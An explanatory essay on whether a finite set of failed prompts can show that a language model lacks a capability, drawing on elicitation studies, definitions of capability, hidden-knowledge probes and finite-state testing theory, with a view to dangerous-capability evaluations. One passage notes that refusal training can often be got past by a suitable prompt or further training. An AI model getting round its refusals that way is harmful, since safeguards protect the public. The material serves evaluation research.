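# Whether finite prompt sets can certify that a language model lacks a capability

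## Testing for a capability with prompts

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, such as a question, an instruction or the opening lines of a document, and generates words that plausibly follow. Because its developers train it on a very large body of text rather than programming in each ability, they have to find out afterwards what it can do, mostly by giving it tasks and marking the answers. A right answer is good evidence that the model can do the task. Wrong answers, even a long run of them, are harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to do the task or may do it well when the request is worded differently.

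### How a prompt becomes an answer

A prompt is the text that a user gives a language model. Software first splits it into tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is often a single token, a rare word is several, and a number like 4837 may be one token or four, depending on the model. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. GPT-3's vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so an answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred runs. The prompt and the output must together fit in the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once.

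Test results can depend on how the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same output every time. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, usually after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. A temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding. Suppose the right answer is a single token with a probability of 10%, and a wrong one has 30%. Greedy decoding will never produce the right answer, however often the evaluator repeats the prompt. With twenty random samples, the probability of getting it at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

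### One multiplication, two prompts

A prompt might ask for only the product of 4837 and 2964, which is 14,336,868. The model has to produce the leading digits before it has written down any working. A typical wrong answer has the right length, starts with 14 and ends in 8, but has errors in the middle. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Faith and Fate* why the first and last digits come out right. The first digits of a product correlate strongly with the first digits of the factors, and the last digit depends only on the factors' last digits, so a model can learn both patterns without multiplying. GPT-4 got 59% of their three-digit by three-digit problems right, and its accuracy fell to near zero as the numbers grew.

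Another prompt contains instructions to split 2964 into 2000, 900, 60 and 4, write out the four partial products (9,674,000, 4,353,300, 290,220 and 19,348) and add them. Each partial product is an easier problem, and once the model has written it down, it can use it when generating later tokens. A model that fails with the first prompt can therefore pass with this one, even though nothing inside the model has changed.

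In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) varied only the prompt given to one OpenAI model, which they ran at temperature zero without further training. With worked examples that spelled out every step, the model made about one-fifth as many errors on long multiplication as it did with the best alternative prompt, and about one-ninth as many on long addition. They stopped the addition test at 19 digits because longer problems began to exceed the model's 8,000-token context window.

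Scores on school word problems also depend on the prompt. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of these problems, rose from 16% to 47% when the prompt included examples with the reasoning written out. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) gives a more recent comparison, using a diffusion model, which can fill in its tokens out of order. On the same 247 GSM8K questions, the model got 45.7% right when told to give only the final answer and 72.9% when told to work step by step. When the software made it fill in tokens block by block, the step-by-step score rose to 85.4%, while the direct-answer score did not change. The result of a test therefore depends on the decoding method as well as the prompt. The model also usually wrote out its reasoning without being told to. When the instruction concerned only the format of the last line, 96.4%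 of its answers to the first 250 questions contained reasoning.

Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, even without a prompt like the second one. They still fail, but on harder problems. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), models without such reasoning did very poorly at multiplication, and the reasoning models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 attempted 40 multiplications at each size, six times each. It always succeeded up to six digits by six digits and almost always failed beyond twelve by twelve.

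A good prompt also does not work for every model. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) reports results for a prompt much like the one above, applied to five-digit numbers. Claude got every problem right, Gemini 95%, and GPT-4o 5%, although GPT-4o carried out at least 95% of the individual steps correctly. At ten digits, all three scored zero. An evaluator cannot tell from that score whether a better prompt would have worked. The choice of numbers can matter too. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that small changes to the factors can turn a right answer into a wrong one under deterministic decoding.

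Evaluators call the search for a model's best performance elicitation. It includes better prompts, worked examples, tools such as a calculator, repeated sampling and further training. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a language model built for Tamil, gives a small example of how hard the results can be to interpret. In an informal comparison, two versions of the model failed every multi-step reasoning prompt. The developers then wrote 40 questions with one checkable answer each and tried three styles of prompt. One version got 14 right when it answered directly and 17 with worked examples, a gain too small to meet the bar they had set beforehand. But its score on the 12 arithmetic word problems rose from 3 to 11, so its score on the other 28 questions fell from 11 to 6. The total hid both the gain in arithmetic and the possibility that the worked examples did harm elsewhere. This breakdown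 was not part of the preset rule and the numbers are tiny, so it is weak evidence.

### A fixed rule and a starting state

A much simpler kind of system raises the same difficulty. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, that all update together in discrete steps. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its near neighbours. The starting states of all the cells form the initial configuration. In one example, the grid is a single endless row of black or white cells, and a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black and otherwise turns white. If every cell starts white, the row stays white forever. If a single cell starts black, the next step has two black cells with a gap between them, and the successive rows, stacked under one another, form a pattern of nested triangles. Someone who had tried only the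 all-white row might conclude that the rule never produces a pattern.

A language model resembles the automaton in several ways. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, and they stay fixed in ordinary use, like the automaton's rule. The prompt corresponds to the initial configuration, and generation repeatedly applies the same function to the result of the previous step. If a cellular automaton can look dead from one starting state and show very rich behavior from another, perhaps a model that has failed a thousand prompts could still show the capability on a different one. The comparison is imperfect. For example, random sampling has no counterpart in the automaton above. How much the comparison proves depends on how much such differences matter.

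### Dijkstra's remark and its descendant

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra raised the same problem for ordinary software and hardware in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). His example was a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Testing the circuit fully would mean trying all 2⁵⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁶) possible multiplications, which would take more than 10,000 years at some tens of microseconds each. A tester can therefore try only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

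Dijkstra's remedy is less famous than his remark. He argued that one has to look at a mechanism's structure, because nobody can convincingly demonstrate that it is correct while treating it as a black box. The same sentence appears in his working paper of August 1969, *Structured programming*, where he concludes that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program text.

The computer scientist Alan Perlis disagreed at the NATO conference in Rome in October 1969, whose proceedings appeared as *Software Engineering Techniques*, edited by Buxton and Randell (1970). He argued that much of the complexity of programs is spurious and that a number of well-studied test cases will exhaust the problem, so the work lies in finding the right cases. Dijkstra answered with a short form of his remark. Perlis had a point, because if a program treats a million inputs in exactly the same way, one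 test can stand for all of them. But someone has to know that the program treats them alike, and the test results alone do not establish this. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* attributes a plainer exception to Dijkstra's own discussion. If a function has only finitely many inputs, trying every one proves it correct, although this would have taken too long for the multiplier.

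An evaluator who says that a language model lacks a capability claims that it fails on every prompt in some range. One success refutes this claim, just as one failure refutes the claim of Dijkstra's tester that a program works on every input. Testing every prompt would also take far longer than testing every input in Dijkstra's example. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 8,000, the number of prompts that exactly fill the window has more than 37,000 digits, while Dijkstra's 2⁵⁴ has 17.

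Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who spent much of the summer of 2020 experimenting with GPT-3, applied the remark to that model. He wrote that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence, and he cared about whether any prompt worked. GPT-3 might fail because the prompt was badly written, it held too few examples or the sampling settings were wrong. When people showed him a "failure", he had often found that the tester was at fault.

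Arram Sabeti made the same point that July in *GPT-3*, a blog post on arr.am. He asked GPT-3 for the opening of a story, keeping the title and the author's name the same and changing only the line above them. He tried four such lines five times each, including one that announced an award-winning short story and one that announced a story from a fan-fiction site. The openings labeled award-winning read better to him, and those labeled fan fiction had more spelling and grammar mistakes. The evidence is one person's judgment of twenty samples, but the mechanism is plausible. A model that continues text will continue bad writing with more bad writing, so poor output may be an accurate imitation of the kind of writing the prompt suggested.

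Branwen supported his version with two comparisons to people. The first was with a psychologist testing a child's intelligence, who has to build rapport first and find out whether the child is frightened, bored or working in a second language. A child can very easily fail such a test on purpose but is unlikely to do brilliantly by accident, so a low score from a hostile child means little. The second was with surveys, where a small share of people will agree to nearly anything. About 4% may say that lizard people rule the earth, and some respondents report having had a fatal heart attack, but nobody concludes from these answers that people cannot think.

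The comparison with the child correctly suggests that a high score has fewer possible explanations than a low one. In our multiplication example, a model is unlikely to produce 14,336,868 by luck, though it might well guess the answer to 6 + 8. But a psychologist who has won the child's trust, checked the language and repeated the test on another day does eventually conclude that a low score reflects the child's ability. The survey comparison is weaker, because it shows only that a few per cent of answers are noise, which can explain an occasional wrong answer but not a model that gets two hundred out of two hundred wrong.

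Branwen was also less strict in practice than his slogan suggests. He listed four common causes of failure (a context window that is too short, a poor prompt, tokenization that hides relevant information, and noisy sampling) and said he would consider explanations like "language models will never solve X" once he had ruled these out. He came close to concluding that GPT-3 lacked a capability when he tested it on parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. GPT-3's probabilities for the two possible answers stayed almost exactly equal however many examples he added, and he saw no trace of learning. This is better evidence than wrong answers alone, because the probabilities could have revealed a lean towards the right answer even where the model answered wrongly.

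### What depends on the answer

In 2020 this was largely an argument about whether GPT-3 was clever. Now it also affects decisions about releasing models and what safeguards they need. Developers of the largest models and outside evaluators inform those decisions by publishing findings that a given model does not reach a dangerous level of ability, for instance at helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The findings are based partly on tests that the model failed. If someone finds a better prompt after release, users could use it to get the model to do what it failed to do in testing.

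If a model fails every time on a finite set of prompts, can those failures certify that it lacks a stated capability? Here, a capability is what a model can do under a stated range of prompts, effort and success rate. Finite evidence certifies a claim if, together with its stated assumptions, it either entails the claim or bounds the probability that the claim is wrong.

There are three competing answers to whether a finite set of prompts can certify that a model lacks a capability. The first is that it cannot, because there is always an untried prompt that might have worked. The second is that it can under stated assumptions, for example that the set covers the whole range of prompts in question or is a random sample from it. The third, which is closest to Dijkstra's remedy, is that prompts can certify absence only when combined with other evidence, such as what further training brings out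 or what goes on inside the model.

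## What counts as having a capability

Suppose a model multiplies 4837 by 2964 correctly only when the prompt sets out the steps. Two evaluators could agree about every output and still disagree about whether the model can multiply four-digit numbers, because they mean different things by "can". The definition matters even more for a claim that a model lacks a capability, because under one common definition hardly any model lacks any capability.

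### Four definitions

A task such as four-digit multiplication is a set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, distinguish the problem from the prompt. In multiplication, a problem is a pair of numbers. A prompting strategy is any function that turns each problem into a prompt, for instance by putting the numbers into a standard question. Let s(p) be the probability that the model answers prompt p correctly under fixed decoding settings. Under greedy decoding, s(p) is always 0 or 1. Let τ be the success rate the evaluator requires, such as 0.9.

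Under the existential definition, one working prompt is enough:

∃ p ∈ P : s(p) ≥ τ

P is the set of all prompts that fit in the context window. To have the capability for a whole task, a model has to reach the threshold on nearly all the problems with a single prompting strategy. Harding and Sharadin call a version of this the orthodox analysis, and they think people in machine learning generally assume it.

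The statistical definition uses an average over prompts instead of the best one:

E[s(p)] ≥ τ, for p ∼ D

D is a stated distribution of prompts, such as the questions that pupils type into a homework app, and E is the average over that distribution. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) likewise defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. A single failed item therefore does not show that the capability is missing.

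The budgeted definition is about a person who uses the model:

Pr(success | M, k, B) ≥ τ

M is the model, k is the person's skill and tools, and B is the money and time available. The probability has to cover which prompts such a person would think of, as well as the randomness in sampling. Anyone with a keyboard can physically type the best possible prompt, so a formula that assumed they would type it would reduce to the existential definition. Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model even if the model cannot create malware itself, but they leave claims about users to another paper.

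Their own proposal, the conditional definition, is roughly that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it tried. They use "tried" in a sense that does not require the model to have intentions.

### A prompt that contains the answer

Harding and Sharadin give the example of a prompt that tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but nobody would take this as evidence that it can add. The same trick works for any other text short enough to fit in the model's context window. If an unproven conjecture has a proof of a few pages, some prompt contains that proof and asks the model to repeat it. Under the existential definition, a model that can copy text can therefore prove the conjecture, even though nobody knows the proof.

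Requiring one prompting strategy for the whole task does not help if the strategy can be any function from problems to prompts, because the function can do the multiplication itself and write the product into the prompt. A better rule is that the evaluator must fix the wording before seeing the numbers, leaving only a slot for them. That stops anyone from pasting in individual answers, but the fixed wording could still include a table of all the answers. A complete addition table for two-digit numbers has 8,100 entries. At ten tokens an entry, it takes 81,000 tokens, which many current models can read at once. A table for four-digit multiplication would have 81 million entries, so the limit on prompt length rules it out.

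Long prompts can also succeed by luck, without containing any answers. Suppose a model does no better than coin tosses on 100 yes-or-no questions, but its answers change with a ten-token opening that the evaluator puts before every question. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10⁴⁷ such openings, and each has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) of producing a perfect score, so roughly 80 quadrillion of them should produce one. If the opening can have only five tokens, the probability that any of them produces a perfect score is at most about one in four million. A perfect score with a five-token opening would therefore be good evidence that the model is not just guessing, but the mere existence of a ten-token opening that works would not be. An evaluator can expose a lucky opening by testing it on new questions, where it should get about half right.

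The existential definition is close to trivial unless it limits the length of the prompt or how much information about the answers the prompt can contain.

### A prompt that spells out every step

Instructions for long multiplication are short and work for every pair of numbers, so limiting a prompt's length or requiring fixed wording does not exclude them. They contain no information about the particular product. It seems reasonable to count a model that succeeds with them as able to multiply, at least in the sense that a pupil with the method written on a card can.

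Harding and Sharadin reach a similar verdict. In their view, getting a model to write out its reasoning makes it more likely to succeed when it tries, but does not affect whether it tries. They think worked examples make the model attempt the intended task rather than some other one. Under the statistical definition, whether the model has the capability depends on how often such instructions occur in D. A model could count as having the capability if the prompts come from teachers who write out the method, but not if they come from pupils who just type the sum.

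But instructions can also contain part of the solution. A prompt that supplies the four partial products of 4837 × 2964 leaves the model only an addition, and many possible prompts give less help than that but more than the bare question. If a model could carry out any program written into its prompt, then under the existential definition it would be capable of every computable task whose program and intermediate steps fit in its context window.

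The budgeted definition handles this best because it specifies what the person already knows. An experienced chemist might write out every step of a synthesis and get the model to repeat it. An evaluator would learn little from that success about what a novice could do, since the chemist supplied the difficult part, and little about the chemist, who could have managed without the model. For decisions about safeguards, the useful quantity is often the difference between the person's probability of success with the model and without it.

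### One success in a million samples

Suppose the required success rate τ is very low. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token at random from the vocabulary. It has some chance of producing any text, including a correct proof, but they conclude that very few claims about its abilities are true. A real language model also gives every token some probability, although sampling software often excludes unlikely ones. So evidence that s(p) is greater than zero is not evidence of a capability.

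How impressive a success rate of one in a million is depends on the success rate of guessing. A model that has learned only the patterns for the first two digits and the last digit of 14,336,868, and guesses the five in between, will be right once in 100,000 attempts on average. One success in a million samples is worse than this partial guessing. One working 300-token program in a million samples would be much more impressive, because UNIFORM would essentially never write one.

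*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks with two thresholds on the probability of success. Below a tiny value ε, success is effectively impossible. Above a higher value δ, set to exclude "lucky guesses", the model solves the task reliably. Tasks between the two are at the frontier of what the model is learning. This is a sensible way to study training, but a determined user may be able to exploit the tasks in the middle.

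When a model rarely succeeds at a task, whether a user can get a correct answer within budget depends largely on whether answers are easy to check. If each sample has a one-in-a-million chance of success, three million samples give a 95% chance of at least one success. At 1,000 tokens per sample and an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, they cost $3,000. A user looking for an input that crashes a program can run every candidate automatically and keep the one that works. A user who wants a diagnosis has about three correct answers among three million and no way to identify them. The same success probability s(p) can therefore count as a capability under the budgeted definition for one task but not for another. Under the statistical definition, the model lacks both capabilities at any ordinary threshold.

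Philosophers have met the same difficulty with people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a person who rolls a six with a fair die. In a simple sense she was able to do it, since she did it, but she had no control over the result. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, discuss the opposite case of Usain Bolt, who has the ability to run 100 metres in record time although he nearly always fails when he tries. They conclude that the reliability an ability requires varies widely. A plausible reason for treating the two cases differently is that luck is a much better explanation for a six than for a world record. Harding and Sharadin also let the threshold vary, because for something like hate speech an evaluator may care whether the model would produce it in any situation.

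### What it means for a model to try

The conditional definition comes from an old analysis of human ability, on which a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. Both halves have well-known counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses, but has not lost the ability to make it. The philosopher Keith Lehrer describes a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets because they remind him of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose it, so he is unable to take one.

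Philosophers call an ability or disposition "masked" when something prevents it from showing. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, although it would not break if struck. Vetter and Jaster say that, in the same way, a person who can do a handstand keeps that ability when she is drunk or on a shaky boat. Commercial language models have such masks. Harding and Sharadin argue that if a content filter blocked every harmful output, the model and filter together would lack the ability to produce such output, but the model itself would still have it.

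They extend the point to models trained to refuse harmful requests. In their view, this training mostly changes how often a model tries to do harmful things and has little effect on how well it does them when it tries. Part of their evidence is that a suitable prompt, or a little more training, often gets past the refusals. If so, an evaluator who marks each refusal as a failure is measuring willingness rather than capability.

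They judge whether a model is trying by asking whether its output is best explained as directed at the task, and they propose a test. The output should change when the problem changes and stay the same when only the wording does. If the prompt asks for 23 + 34, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but writing "plus" for the plus sign should not. Output from the prompt that says to output 57 fails the test because it stays the same when the numbers change. Their evaluation protocol is to discard every output that fails and look for conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the rest.

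The test detects when the answer has been pasted into the prompt, but it misses a pasted lookup table. A model that looks up sums in an addition table will still change its answer correctly when the numbers change and keep the same answer when only the wording changes. So the conditional definition must also limit what the prompt can contain.

Another weakness of the protocol, which matters for claims of absence, is that it can make a model look more capable than it is. A model at the edge of its ability may get some products right and make errors in the middle digits of others. When the wording changes, its right answers will tend to stay the same, while its wrong answers may turn into different wrong answers. The test would then classify many of the failures as non-attempts and discard them. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence gets weaker as more outputs are discarded. They also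 accept that for some tasks, such as translation, any change in the wording changes the problem, and that behaviour alone may not settle which explanation is best. In such cases they suggest looking inside the model.

The hardest case for the conditional definition, which says a model has a capability if it would succeed when it tried, is a model that could never be made to try. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. Most people would say that the training had removed the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Vetter and Jaster raise the same problem with a patient called Betty, whose coma leaves all the machinery for adding 279 and 315 intact but prevents her from having any mental states. In an important sense she cannot do the sum, because having an ability includes being able to start. Harding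 and Sharadin mention a possible repair, which would require the relevant action to be practically available to the model. They would measure this by the probability of the outputs that carry the action out. The conditional definition would then depend, once again, on how likely the model is to produce those outputs.

### Competence and performance

The conditional definition draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. Tiredness or distraction can interfere with performance, so a failure of performance does not entail a lack of competence.

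It is unclear whether a language model has anything like tiredness. The linguist Roni Katzir has argued that a model's behavior directly reflects its competence, and that more time and resources would not help it as they help a person. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) interprets this as a point about determinism, since the weights and the preceding text fix the probabilities of the next token. That is true for any one prompt, but a model allowed to write out its working has more time and resources in every relevant sense, which changes the result in the multiplication example. Katzir's argument is therefore stronger against someone who attributes a failure to chance than against someone who attributes it to the prompt.

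The same paper proposes that a model's competence is the information in the probabilities it gives to pieces of text, and that its performance is how it responds to prompts. To test whether a model has learned English grammar, an evaluator can give it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities that "are" and "is" come next. Alternatively, the evaluator can quote those words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. To answer well, the model must have learned the grammar and also be able to report on it.

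The experiments compared the two methods on six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. In one task, the models had to separate 395 plausible sentences from implausible ones that differed only in the last word, such as an archer releasing an arrow and an archer releasing an interview. In others, they had to tell grammatical sentences like "Every child has studied" from ungrammatical ones like "Every child have studied". Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. The models' answers to questions also agreed less with the probabilities as the task and the wording moved further from predicting the next word. The paper concludes that failing such questions is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks grammatical knowledge.

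These models are old and the prompts included no worked examples, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models. But whatever its size, an evaluator who asks "Is this a good sentence of English?" is testing two capabilities at once, and a wrong answer does not show which is missing. Outsiders often cannot check this in commercial models, because many developers do not give them access to the full probabilities.

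### An answer the model ranks first and never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for factual knowledge that a model holds internally but does not express. They defined knowledge by ranking so that one definition would cover both internal and expressed knowledge. Each right answer to a question is paired with each plausible wrong one, and the model's degree of knowledge, K, is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. External scores use only the model's token probabilities, while internal scores can use the intermediate numbers it computes to produce those probabilities. A model has hidden knowledge if K is higher with an internal score than with any external one.

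They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The roughly 1,700 questions were about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. For each question, they generated one answer by greedy decoding and another 1,000 by random sampling, and used a language model to mark them. If the reference answer was not among the samples, they added it. For the internal score, they used separate questions to train a probe, a simple linear classifier that tells right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal state. The external scores were the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would output "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

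The probe gave a higher average K than the best external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in those samples. That share fell to 7.2% when the count also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%.

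One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012, and the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", close to zero. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the samples. When the researchers asked the model to verify candidate answers, it scored both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" at 0.98. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, ahead of all the wrong answers.

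This is strong evidence that the models' internal states contain information that sampling does not reveal. The 9% figure is less secure than the average gap. If a question's list has only nine distinct wrong answers, a random ordering puts the right answer first a tenth of the time, so luck may account for part of the 9%. The researchers also asked each question in only one wording, so another prompt might have produced some of the missing answers. A sceptic could also say that recognising an answer someone else supplies is a different capability from producing it.

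The sceptic's distinction between recognising an answer and producing it is useful because the definitions give different verdicts on the two. Under the statistical definition, the model fails at producing the maker's name for anyone who asks the question in the usual way. Under the budgeted definition, a user with the weights, some labelled questions and a catalogue of manufacturers could train a probe and use it to pick out the right name. A user who can only send prompts could have the model check each name in the catalogue, but would still be left with a tie between Volvo Buses and BMW Group. Under the existential definition, the model passes because a prompt can contain the name. Harding and Sharadin allow an evaluator to define success by what happens inside a model, so under the conditional definition the model could pass at recognising the answer and fail at saying it.

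The study also complicates the idea that token probabilities are a model's competence. In the grammar experiments, asking the model for a judgement usually gave worse results than reading its token probabilities. In this study, asking the model whether an answer was correct worked better than using the answer's probability in every setting, and the probe worked better than both. The models and tasks were different, so the results do not contradict each other. But an evaluator who finds no competence with one measure might still find it with another.

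### What a claim of absence would mean

Under the existential definition, a model lacks a capability only if every prompt in P fails. If P contains every possible prompt, any model that can copy has nearly every capability, because a prompt can contain the answer. If P contains only fixed instructions of up to, say, 200 tokens, the claim that a model lacks a capability is meaningful but very strong, because it covers far more instructions than anyone could try.

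Absence in the statistical sense means only that the average success rate on D is below τ. An evaluator can estimate this rate from a random sample, but a low rate is compatible with a prompt that works every time. If one prompt in 10,000 always succeeds and the rest always fail, the average is 0.01%. If someone then posts the successful prompt online and thousands of people copy it, the prompts people use no longer follow the distribution that the evaluator tested.

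A claim of budgeted absence means that people with stated skills and resources would succeed less often than τ. This claim is closest to what a developer needs to know before releasing a model. The claim can become false even if the model doesn't change, because sampling gets cheaper and people share prompts and build better tools. It also doesn't cover anyone with more skill or money than the evaluator assumed.

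Conditional absence means that there are no conditions under which the model reliably succeeds when it tries. A model that lacks a capability in this sense is not merely refusing. Harding and Sharadin's definition covers all conditions, but their protocol tests only several sets of them, so a model that fails every test may still have the capability. They suggest that a little further training can partly replace the search for better conditions, and that a model that then succeeds probably had the capability already.

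"This model cannot multiply" could mean any of these things. Evidence can only bear on a more specific claim, such as that the model correctly answers fewer than 10% of random four-digit multiplication problems under greedy decoding, whatever fixed instruction of up to 200 tokens comes before the numbers.

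## What a finite set of failures can establish

If a single instruction gets a model to 60% accuracy on random four-digit multiplication, the claim that no fixed instruction gets it to 10% is false. A failed instruction is much weaker evidence for that claim, because it shows only that the instruction tested doesn't work.

Under the existential definition, one working prompt, which logicians call a witness, proves that the capability is present, while absence is a claim about every prompt in P. When outputs are sampled randomly, one right answer does not show that a prompt works 90% of the time, so the evaluator has to run it again, preferably on new problems. This takes dozens or hundreds of runs, far fewer than the number of prompts in P.

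### How many prompts there are

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ prompts of exactly 100 tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. Because this number is finite, an evaluator using greedy decoding could in principle run every prompt once and determine whether any of them elicits the capability. No method is guaranteed to settle such questions for programs with unlimited memory. In practice, a billion computers that each tested a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶ prompts.

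Most of these prompts are gibberish, but excluding the gibberish would still leave too many to test. If only ten of the 50,000 tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ prompts. Exhaustive testing works only for very narrow claims. An evaluator could try all 50,000 one-token openings on 100 problems each, which would take five million runs, but doing the same with two-token openings would take 250 billion.

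### A lock with no clicks

A long run of failures may reveal little. Suppose a combination lock has two buttons, 0 and 1, and opens after the correct sequence of 20 presses. A wrong press returns it to the start without any signal. The tester resets the lock before each attempt and presses a button 20 times, so only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible attempts opens it.

A box that has the same buttons but never opens responds to every wrong sequence exactly as the lock does. A tester who has tried all but one of the 1,048,576 possible sequences without success still cannot tell the two apart if the last one might be the code. If the lock's maker picked the code at random, 10,000 different attempts have about a 1% chance of opening it. How much the failures should reduce the tester's confidence that the box is a lock also depends on how plausible that was to begin with.

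The lock is this hard to test because it doesn't indicate partial success. If it clicked after every right button, the tester would learn one digit from each mistake and open it in at most 21 attempts. A language model that gets the first and last digits of a product right is a little like the clicking lock, because its wrong answer still shows partial success.

### Machines that a finite test can certify

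For some machines, a finite set of tests can prove a claim about all inputs. A finite state machine is in one of a fixed number of states, and each input produces an output and either changes the state or leaves it the same. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use the example of a turnstile, which is either locked or unlocked and takes two inputs, a coin and a push. A coin unlocks it, and a push then lets the person through and locks it again. A push fails if the turnstile is locked.

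If a machine that should behave this way has at most two states, three tests are enough to check it: push twice; insert two coins and push; insert one coin and push twice. A push reveals which state the machine is in, so the tests can check where a coin or a push leads from each state. If the machine gives the right output at every step, it will behave correctly for every sequence of coins and pushes, however long.

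Testers call such a set of tests a complete test suite. Vaandrager and Melse trace the idea to Edward Moore's 1956 work on what an experimenter can learn from a machine's outputs, which already included combination locks, and to Frederick Hennie's 1964 work. M. P. Vasilevskii and, in 1978, Tsun Chow independently found the general method, called the W-method. For each state of the specification, the tester takes a short input sequence that reaches it, follows it with every possible sequence of up to k + 1 further inputs, and ends with inputs that tell the states apart. If the machine under test has at most k more states than the specification, passing every test proves the two equivalent.

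Without the condition on the number of states, no finite suite is complete, because a machine could follow the specification for as many inputs as the longest test has and do something else afterwards. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the number of tests grows in proportion to n² × |I|ᵏ⁺¹, where n is the number of states in the specification and |I| the number of possible inputs. For the turnstile, the number is 3 × 2ᵏ, so allowing for one extra state doubles the suite to six tests, and allowing for twenty takes it above three million.

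The combination lock fits this recipe exactly. A box that never opens needs only one state, while the lock has 20, one for each number of correct buttons pressed so far. To certify that a box with at most 20 states never opens, the W-method requires all 1,048,576 sequences of 20 buttons. The bound on the number of states makes certification possible, but the tester still has to try every code.

Vaandrager and Melse argue that a small k is unrealistic because each yes-or-no variable inside a device can double its number of states. Instead of bounding the number of states, they assume that every extra state is within k inputs of a state the tester already knows how to reach. They prove that W-method suites still work under this assumption, which allows many more machines. For instance, the six turnstile tests cover machines of this kind with up to five states, while the original guarantee stopped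 at three. The assumption still excludes a lock whose last states are 19 correct button presses from the start.

An evaluator testing for one capability does not need to know everything a model does, and a narrower claim can require fewer tests. In an example from *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021), four tests were enough to prove that a three-state machine met one stated requirement. A fifth test showed that the machine differed from its specification in another respect. The proof still depended on knowing the number of states.

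It is hard to see how to use any of this on a language model when the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs. A model with greedy decoding and a limited context window has finitely many states, but for such an evaluator the obvious bound on their number is the number of texts that fit in the window. A test suite based on that bound would be at least as long as a list of all the prompts.

### The rule of three

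If the evaluator can't test every prompt, a random sample can still support a claim about a rate. Let r be the probability that a prompt drawn from a stated distribution D, run once, produces a success. If the trials are independent, the probability that n in a row all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. For large r this would be a surprising result. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate that the failures leave reasonably plausible:

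r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound on r is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. The 95% means that if r were above the bound, a run of failures that long would happen less than 5% of the time. For small samples, the exact formula gives a slightly lower bound. *Exact Mixed-Locality Encodings for Resource-Constrained QAOA* (2026), a paper on quantum algorithms, gives upper limits of 9.50% after 30 failures and 22.09% after 12, where the rule of three gives 10% and 25%. It also warns against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, because resampling a list of zeros produces only zeros.

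The same formula gives a stopping rule. In *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), the experimenter picks a tolerance ε, stops after ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ε) consecutive failures and concludes that the rate is below ε. For a tolerance of 1%, that takes 299 failures. The rule never establishes that the rate is zero. If the true rate is 0.5%, an experiment of 1,000 trials will still produce only failures about once in every 150 repetitions.

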